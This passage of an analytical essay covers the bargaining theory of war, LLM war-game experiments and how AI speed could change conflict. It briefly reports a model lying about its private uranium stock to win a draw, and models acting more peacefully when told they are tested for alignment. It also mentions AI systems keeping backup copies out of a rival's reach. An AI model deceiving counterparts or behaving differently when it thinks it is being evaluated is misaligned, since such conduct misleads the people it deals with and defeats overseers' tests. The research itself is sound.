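The scoring makes these refusals less surprising. A win is worth 3 points, peace gives each side 1, and a loss or mutual destruction gives nothing. A model maximizing its expected score should therefore accept peace only if it estimates its chance of winning at below one in three. If the two sides agree on the odds, their chances can't both be that low unless they see a serious risk of mutual destruction, so without that risk there is no bargaining range.

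An ultimatum left room for a deal, because the side that surrendered got half a point and the other still got 3. But surrendering made sense only if a side's chance of winning was below one in six. Accepting a ceasefire was risky because it stopped tank attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch, though launching then took some extra uranium. The opponent could use the pause to finish its weapon, much as Min thinks countries under attack use peace talks to mobilise.

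The only accepted peace proposal included a false claim about private information. DeepSeek V4 Pro announced that it had 25 units of uranium, enough to launch, when it had 24. GLM 5.2 had only 11 and accepted a draw, saying it found the claim credible. GLM couldn't check the claim, and a much weaker opponent could have made the same one. DeepSeek may also have given up a win, because it was only one unit short of being able to launch.

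Ricci's game still provides little evidence about learning from battle. Tank battles reveal almost nothing about the uranium stockpiles that decided most matches. Each turn, the models also saw only the current board, the previous turn's results and a record of the diplomacy, so they couldn't add up the results of earlier battles. They sometimes struggled even to keep track of the board. About 6% of their actions broke the rules, and more than half of these errors came from mistaken beliefs about the board, such as giving orders to a unit that no longer existed.

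In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargain with private information, but over supply contracts, so they don't fight if they fail to agree. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), agents negotiate during a game of conquest. The three best models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, played about as well as the average human, so models at that level can probably handle a more complicated test of the theory.

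### Why the results are hard to interpret

Small changes in a prompt can greatly raise or lower a model's willingness to fight. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts of its costs and chance of success. The average rating was 20.7. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the overall average fell to 7.3, and each model's own average also fell.

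The chance of success had the largest effect on ratings for 17 of the 20 models without the extra sentence, but adding it made civilian casualties the largest factor for 12. This matters for any test of learning, because a model that gives less weight to its chance of winning may respond less to battle results even if it interprets them correctly.

Models can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios and asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and seven of the models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. With so much variation, Payne's 21 games are too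 few to establish how each model behaves in each kind of crisis.

The language of a prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same final decision in different languages, after nine rounds of escalation that the models couldn't influence. Launching nuclear weapons was always the winning move. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended it far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

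That experiment presented the decision as a move in a board game, partly so that all nine models would engage with it. A model might launch a nuclear weapon in a board game but not in a real crisis. But a model may also act more peacefully than usual when it identifies a scenario as a possible safety test, as in Chupilkin's second study. Simulated wars could therefore make models look either more or less aggressive than they are.

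The agents also lose nothing real when they fight. Researchers can write in the prompt that millions will die, but if this barely affects an agent's choices, it has little reason to settle.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that war games played by language models provide data about the models, not about human conflict. This objection matters less if the aim is to learn about AI systems. A bigger problem is their explanation of why models escalate, which is that the published literature on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's work, contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to de-escalate or tolerate defeat.

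A model trained on this literature may repeat the theory instead of providing independent evidence for it. When Chupilkin's agents knew there were ten periods, Gemini wrote "I will use backward induction" and concluded that it should attack immediately. Backward induction is a textbook method of reasoning from the last period to the first. The result matches the theory, but we can't tell whether Gemini was responding to its incentives or recalling the standard answer.

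### A better test of learning from battle

None of the three war games has everything needed to test whether agents learn from fighting and then settle:

| Game | Hidden strength | Repeated fighting | Offers to divide the prize | Recorded forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | No | No | No | No, only reasons for each choice |
| Payne | No, only resolve | Yes | No | Of the opponent's next move |
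| Ricci | Yes | Yes | No, only peace, ceasefires and ultimatums | No |

A better experiment could use the earlier example with three types of opponent. The researcher would privately tell B whether it was weak, moderate or strong. The two agents would bargain over 100 points, and every battle would destroy some of the points. Before each battle, one agent would propose a division. If the other refused, they would fight, and a computer would draw the winner at random using the odds for B's type. The agents would then bargain again.

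After every offer and every battle, A would privately estimate the probability of each type of B and predict who would win a war fought to the finish. The researcher could check whether each battle changed these forecasts as much as Bayes' rule requires, and whether A's next offer changed to match. Asking for forecasts might change how an agent plays, so some agents should play without being asked.

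The researcher would also need a version in which both agents knew B's type. In Slantchev's model, they should then settle on the first offer. If they fought just as often as before, a lack of information about strength wouldn't explain the fighting. In another version, the agents would fight without seeing who had won, which would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the losses.

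The researcher could make the losses matter by taking them from a budget of computing time that the agents needed for a later task. Describing the dispute as a quarrel over storage space, without military terms, would make it harder for a model to recognise the theory. Each version would probably need hundreds of games because models' answers vary so much.

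## Whether faster learning shortens or sharpens conflict

Language models can exchange an offer and a reply in seconds, and AI systems in a real conflict might fight as quickly as they negotiate. Whether this would make the conflict less destructive depends on what speeds up: how often the sides make offers, how often they fight, how much each battle reveals, or how fast a side interprets a result and acts on it. A war can also end sooner but involve just as many battles and as much destruction.

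In the earlier 60–40 example, an observer needed about 37 battles to be 95% sure which army was better. If each battle destroys 1 of the 100 in dispute, a change of pace has these effects:

| | Clock time | Battles | Total destroyed | Destroyed per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One battle a week | 37 weeks | 37 | 37 | 1 |
| Ten battles a week | 26 days | 37 | 37 | 10 |
| One battle a week, each as revealing as in the 80–20 contest | 5 weeks | 5 | 5 | 1 |

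Fighting ten times faster shortens the war from 37 weeks to 26 days, but the observer still needs 37 battles because speed doesn't make each battle better evidence. The sides lose as much as before in a tenth of the time. To lose less, they would need to learn more from each battle. AI systems might do this by recording every shot and movement instead of just who won, although a thousand details from one battle in a storm are much weaker evidence than a thousand battles, because the same storm affects all of them.

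Human wars didn't get shorter as weapons and messages got faster. Ramos-Mercado finds in *Reasons for Peace* that interstate wars lasted nearly 11 months on average between 1823 and 1913, and about four and a half months longer after 1913. He estimates that an army lost between 76 and 165 soldiers a day in the earlier period and between 117 and 243 in the later one. Armies had also grown, so the share of soldiers lost each day stayed roughly the same. Much else changed after 1914, so these averages can't isolate the effect of speed.

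### Rapid offers when only costs are uncertain

In Powell's 2004 model, the two armies meet at fixed intervals, and side A can make offers between those meetings. If A is unsure only of B's costs, the chance of any battle falls toward zero as offers become more frequent, and the dispute ends almost at once (Proposition 3).

An example from Fearon and Jin shows why, although in their version the fighting continues while the sides talk. The prize yields 100 a year. During a war, A gets 30 a year, while B gets 50 if fighting costs it little and 10 if fighting costs it a lot. Neither army can collapse. A is 75% sure that B's costs are high, and both sides value next year's income at about 95% of this year's. Their formulas give these results:

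| Time between offers | A's first offer (per year) | Chance that B refuses it | Longest war | Average loss per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 44.4 | 57% | 3 years | 42 |
| One month | 49.5 | 56% | 3 months | 3.4 |
| One day | 49.98 | 56% | 3 days | 0.1 |

B refuses at most three offers, however often A makes them. Before making its last offer, which is 50, A decides whether to try a slightly lower one first. If B's costs are high, the lower offer saves A as much as B would lose by fighting one more round, which is 40 if a round lasts a year. If B's costs are low, B refuses, and A loses 20 by fighting another year. A therefore tries the lower offer only if it thinks the chance of high costs is above one in three. With daily offers, the gain and the loss are both 365 times smaller, so the cut-off stays the same. The cut-offs for A's earlier offers hardly change either. If A starts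 out thinking the chance of high costs is 75%, it still takes three refusals to reach the last offer, and these take less time when offers come faster.

Rapid offers make it pointless for A to try to find out more about B. A high-cost B would settle for 10 a year if it thought A would never offer more, but when the next offer is a day away, it loses almost nothing by waiting. So A ends up giving every B nearly what the toughest B would demand. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who argued in 1972 that a monopolist can't keep the price of a durable good high if buyers expect it to cut the price soon.

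### Rapid offers when strength is uncertain

Powell's Proposition 4 covers uncertainty about the distribution of power. Unless A's first offer is good enough for the toughest type of B, there is some chance of at least one battle, no matter how many offers A can make beforehand.

In the earlier example, a strong B would win 60% of the time and a weak B 30%, the prize is worth 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A strong B therefore needs 50 to settle, and a weak B needs 20. If A were going to raise its offer to 50 before the first battle, a weak B would wait for that offer, so A would have to give 50 to either type and keep 50. But A expects 60 from fighting a weak B and 30 from fighting a strong one. If A is 90% sure that B is weak, it expects 57 from war, which is more than the 50 it would keep by settling, so it won't raise its offer that far.

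If A is less than two-thirds sure, it does better to make an offer that even the toughest type will accept, and rapid offers can end the dispute almost at once. If A is more sure, some Bs will have to fight. This fighting is another consequence of interdependent values, so it can't happen when only B's costs are uncertain.

Fearon and Jin calculate how much faster offers help in each case:

| What A doesn't know | Time between offers | Chance of war | Average length of a war |
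|---|---|---|---|
| B's costs | Month | 58% | 2 months |
| | Day | 56% | About 3 days |
| B's costs, and whether B would win 49% or 51% of wars to the finish | Month | 78% | 4.4 months |
| | Day | 81% | 3.2 months |
| Whether B can survive (a weak B lasts 1 year on average) | Month | 77% | 15 months |
| | Week | 85% | 12 months |
| Whether B can survive (a weak B lasts 3 years on average) | Month | 87% | 41 months |
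| | Week | 97% | 36 months |

When strength is uncertain, more frequent offers make wars shorter but more common. A weak B loses less by waiting a week for the next offer than by waiting a month, so it is more likely to refuse the first one. The model counts every refusal as the start of a war, and some of the extra wars last only a week or two. In the last case, the two effects almost cancel out. If disputes that settle immediately count as zero months, the average dispute involves about 36 months of fighting with monthly offers and 35 with weekly ones.

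Once A is optimistic enough, no increase in the number of offers can push the length of the longest war below a certain floor. If a weak B is as likely as a strong one to last through each month of fighting, the floor is:

2 × ln(1 ÷ *s*) ÷ (ρ + λ)

Here *s* is what A and a weak B would together save by settling, divided by how much more a strong B needs than a weak one. In the example, *s* is 20 ÷ 30. The discount rate ρ is 5% a year, and λ is the rate at which fighting makes one army or the other collapse. If a fight to the finish would last a year on average, λ is 1 and the longest war is about nine months.

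If the armies fight ten times faster, with the same losses in each battle, the longest war lasts only about a month. But when a strong B holds out for its terms, the risk that one army collapses before B gets them barely changes, rising from 54% to 55%.

### Battles that outrun messages

Powell's example of fighting that was faster than bargaining is the Battle of New Orleans. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty in Ghent on 24 December 1814. Before the news crossed the Atlantic, a British army attacked Andrew Jackson's defences outside the city on 8 January 1815 and lost about 2,000 men. The treaty still needed ratification, so the war wasn't legally over, but the battle could no longer affect the terms. Ramos-Mercado excludes such fighting from his data for that reason.

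The number of pointless battles fought after an order to stop is sent equals the rate of fighting multiplied by the time the order takes to arrive. If it takes two weeks, armies that fight once a week will fight two more battles, and armies that fight ten times a week will fight 20. If each battle carries a 10% chance that one side collapses, the chance of a collapse before the order arrives rises from 19% at the slower rate to 88% at the faster one.

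AI systems can send a message across the world in a fraction of a second, so the delay would come from elsewhere. An enemy might jam the signal, or a drone might lose contact and keep following its last orders. The most likely cause is probably people, since a government might let its systems choose targets but insist on approving every offer itself. If approval took a day and the systems fought one battle a minute, they would fight 1,440 battles between an offer and the reply. Automating the fighting but not the bargaining would therefore be the worst combination. Governments could avoid it by slowing the fighting to the pace of their own decisions, or by authorising their systems in advance to accept any deal within certain limits.

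Faster messages also don't help sides that refuse nearly every deal, as the language models in Ricci's war game did.

### Attrition until news arrives

In Ramos-Mercado's model, both sides know exactly how strong the other is. He points out that in about a quarter of wars, one side faces an enemy with ten times its military capacity, and he doubts that the weaker side in such a war misjudges which army is stronger. Each side is unsure whether the other is obstinate, meaning it is fighting for revenge or national honour and will never accept less than the whole prize. Obstinate types are rare, but an ordinary side can gain by pretending to be one.

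The war goes through these stages:

1. The weaker side may give up the whole prize at the start.
2. If it doesn't, a war of attrition follows. At every moment, each side has some chance of giving in, and the longer it holds out, the more its opponent suspects that it is obstinate.
3. Occasionally, the fighting destroys part of the prize. One side may then give in at once. If neither does, a new war of attrition begins, in which both are quicker to concede.

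The war can also end with a decisive victory. The line of communication can break at any time, after which the sides have to fight until one wins.

How often the weaker side gives in at the start depends on how much each side would lose if they got stuck in a war without talks. Suppose each side has a 1% chance of being obstinate, and they don't fight while they negotiate. If the stronger side would lose half as much as the weaker one, the weaker side gives in at the start 90% of the time. If the stronger side would lose nine tenths as much, the weaker side does so only 37% of the time.

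Active fighting pressures both sides to concede sooner than they would during a ceasefire. Ramos-Mercado concludes that pauses in the fighting make wars both more likely and longer. But a war with long pauses can last longer and still destroy less, since the armies aren't fighting for part of it. His statistical evidence is also weak. The association between talks held during a pause and more fighting afterwards is not statistically significant, and sides may pause most often in the wars that are hardest to end.

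If AI systems made everything in this model happen ten times as fast, the war would last a tenth as long, with the same total losses. Changing only one rate can also matter less than it seems. In the ceasefire version, if the line of communication is ten times as likely to break on any given day, both sides give in ten times as fast, so the risk that it breaks before either concedes stays the same.

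### Risks that grow faster

Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, prove a similar result for crises that could end in disaster. Two sides escalate until one concedes or they reach a hidden threshold at which both lose everything. Each side knows roughly what winning is worth to itself but not to the other, and they can't make offers. When the danger builds faster, both sides stop sooner, so the overall risk stays exactly the same. For example, if conceding is worth 1 and winning is equally likely to be worth any amount between 1 and 2 to each side, the chance that one side concedes in time is 87%, whether the danger builds over months or seconds.

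The risk does depend on how well each side knows its own interests. If neither side could tell where in that range its value lay, the chance of a peaceful end would be 80% instead of 87%. With more at stake, so that winning is worth anywhere from 1 to 11, the chance is 29% if neither side knows its value and 53% if both do. A side that learns it has little to gain gives way early, and the crisis ends as soon as either side gives way. But if the two sides start out unequally informed, improving only one side's knowledge can make disaster more likely.

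The result about speed depends on both sides knowing how fast the danger is growing and being able to concede at any moment. Automated weapons could remove both conditions. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that such weapons are likely to spread, start an arms race and make crises less stable. Opposing forces watching each other at close range would have to react almost instantly, and nobody could have tested the two sides' software together. A malfunction on one side could set off a response on the other before any person understood what had happened.

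Paul Scharre's *Army of None* calls this a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Trading programs had reacted to each other's sales, and a five-second automatic pause on the Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall. Scharre points out that no equivalent authority can pause a war. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also compares the flash crash to automated retaliation systems.

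*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments try to look tough by writing stricter rules of defence into their drones, and each automated counterattack crosses a more serious boundary than the one before. If every response is 20% larger than the attack it answers, the 25th is about 95 times the size of the first attack. At one response a day, governments have more than three weeks to change the rules before the conflict reaches that size, but at one a second they have less than half a minute. If every response is 20% smaller than the attack it answers, the exchange dies out at any speed.

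So far, all of this is inference from accidents in other fields and from how the weapons would work. Altmann and Sauer draw on the Cold War and on remotely controlled aircraft, and a stock market is a loose analogy for a war.

### The gain from striking first

Faster weapons can also remove the bargaining range by increasing the advantage of attacking first, even if both sides know everything about each other. In the first war example, A wins with probability 0.6 and the range runs from 50 to 70. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by five percentage points. A can expect 55, after costs, from attacking first. B can reduce A's chance to 55% by attacking first, so B will concede at most 65. The range shrinks to between 55 and 65. If attacking first adds ten points, only a 60–40 split remains, and if it adds more, no split is acceptable to both sides. Fearon's general condition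 for a bargaining range is that the difference between A's chance of winning when it attacks first and when B does is smaller than the combined costs of war.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could destroy an enemy's command systems, or even its nuclear weapons, especially quickly. An AI system that could shut down its rival's data centres in a second would have a similar advantage. It would attack before receiving any offers from its rival, so it would learn nothing from them. Nearly all the wars in Chupilkin's first experiment began in the first period, before the attacker had received an offer.

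Forces that can survive a first attack reduce this danger. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed if they are confident they could strike back. An AI system might get similar protection from backup copies in places its rival can't reach, because it could then more safely wait to find out whether an attack was real.

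### Strength that changes during the war

Suppose that in the 60–40 example there is a small chance, between any two battles, that the armies trade places and the stronger becomes the weaker. Even an endless run of victories then can't make the observer certain:

| Chance of a reversal between battles | Highest confidence the observer can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 91% |
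| 10% | 83% |

An observer who wants 95% confidence will never get it if the chance of a reversal is 5%, however long the war lasts.

Here, faster fighting does improve learning. If the stronger army becomes the weaker one about once every 20 weeks, an observer who sees one battle a week can never be more than 91% confident about which is stronger. At ten battles a week, that limit rises to 99%. The sides still have to fight the battles, but they can fight more of them before the balance of strength changes.

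AI systems might change faster than armies do. Goldstein gives three reasons in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* AI systems improve steadily with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as systems grow, and AI systems may help to improve their successors. But only relative strength determines who wins. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, threats and defences could both advance at the speed of AI. If they kept pace with each other, two rivals might both improve very quickly without changing the balance between them.

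If one side improves faster than the other, lack of information may no longer be what causes the war. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and yields 5 a year, and both sides again value next year at 95% of this year. B has a 40% chance of winning today, so it expects 30 from fighting. To persuade B to wait, A can offer it at most this year's 5. Next year, A can give B only what B could then get by fighting.

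If A's chance of winning rises by two points over the year, B could get 28 by fighting next year, which is worth 26.6 to it now. Waiting can therefore be worth up to 31.6 to B, and the two sides can keep the peace. If A's chance rises by ten points over the year, waiting is worth at most 24, and B fights now. The same ten-point rise spread over five years wouldn't cause a war. In this example, B fights if A's chance rises by more than about 3.7 points a year.

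Goldstein makes the same distinction between gradual and sudden shifts, and finds sudden ones more dangerous. In one of his historical cases, Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the year of the Trans-Siberian railway's completion, which would have let Russia bring far more troops to the Far East. He also thinks that people and AI systems might struggle to compromise over whether the systems may improve themselves, because allowing even a limited improvement would shift power by a limited amount.

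A rival can't solve this problem by learning faster. If B finds out sooner that A is about to gain ten points, B just attacks sooner.

### Which kind of speed has which effect

The table assumes that everything else stays the same. The entries marked as inferences go beyond what the models prove.

| What gets faster | Clock time | Number of battles | Total destruction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
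| Offers, if only costs are uncertain | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | Powell's Proposition 3; Fearon and Jin |
| Offers, if strength is uncertain and A is confident that B is weak | Falls, but only to a floor | Some risk of a battle remains | Falls a little, though more disputes turn violent | Powell's Proposition 4 and Fearon and Jin's proof of the floor; the effect on destruction is an inference from their examples |
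| Battles, if offers keep pace | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Calculation from the battle count |
| Battles, if offers don't keep pace | Unclear | Rises | Rises | Inference |
| Learning, because each battle reveals more | Falls | Falls | Usually falls, though bad news can make war more likely | Battle count and Fey's model; inference for AI systems |
| Analysis of results and orders to stop | Falls | Falls | Falls | Inference |
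| The growth of a shared risk, if both sides can see it and concede in time | Falls | Not in the model | Chance of disaster unchanged | Sorokin and Winter |
| First strikes | May fall | May fall | Rises, because more wars start | Fearon's condition; inference for AI systems |
| Automated retaliation, if each response exceeds the last | Falls | Rises before anyone can intervene | Rises | Inference |
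| Changes in relative strength | Rises if the sides are still learning | Rises if the sides are still learning | Rises, partly through preventive attacks | Inference |
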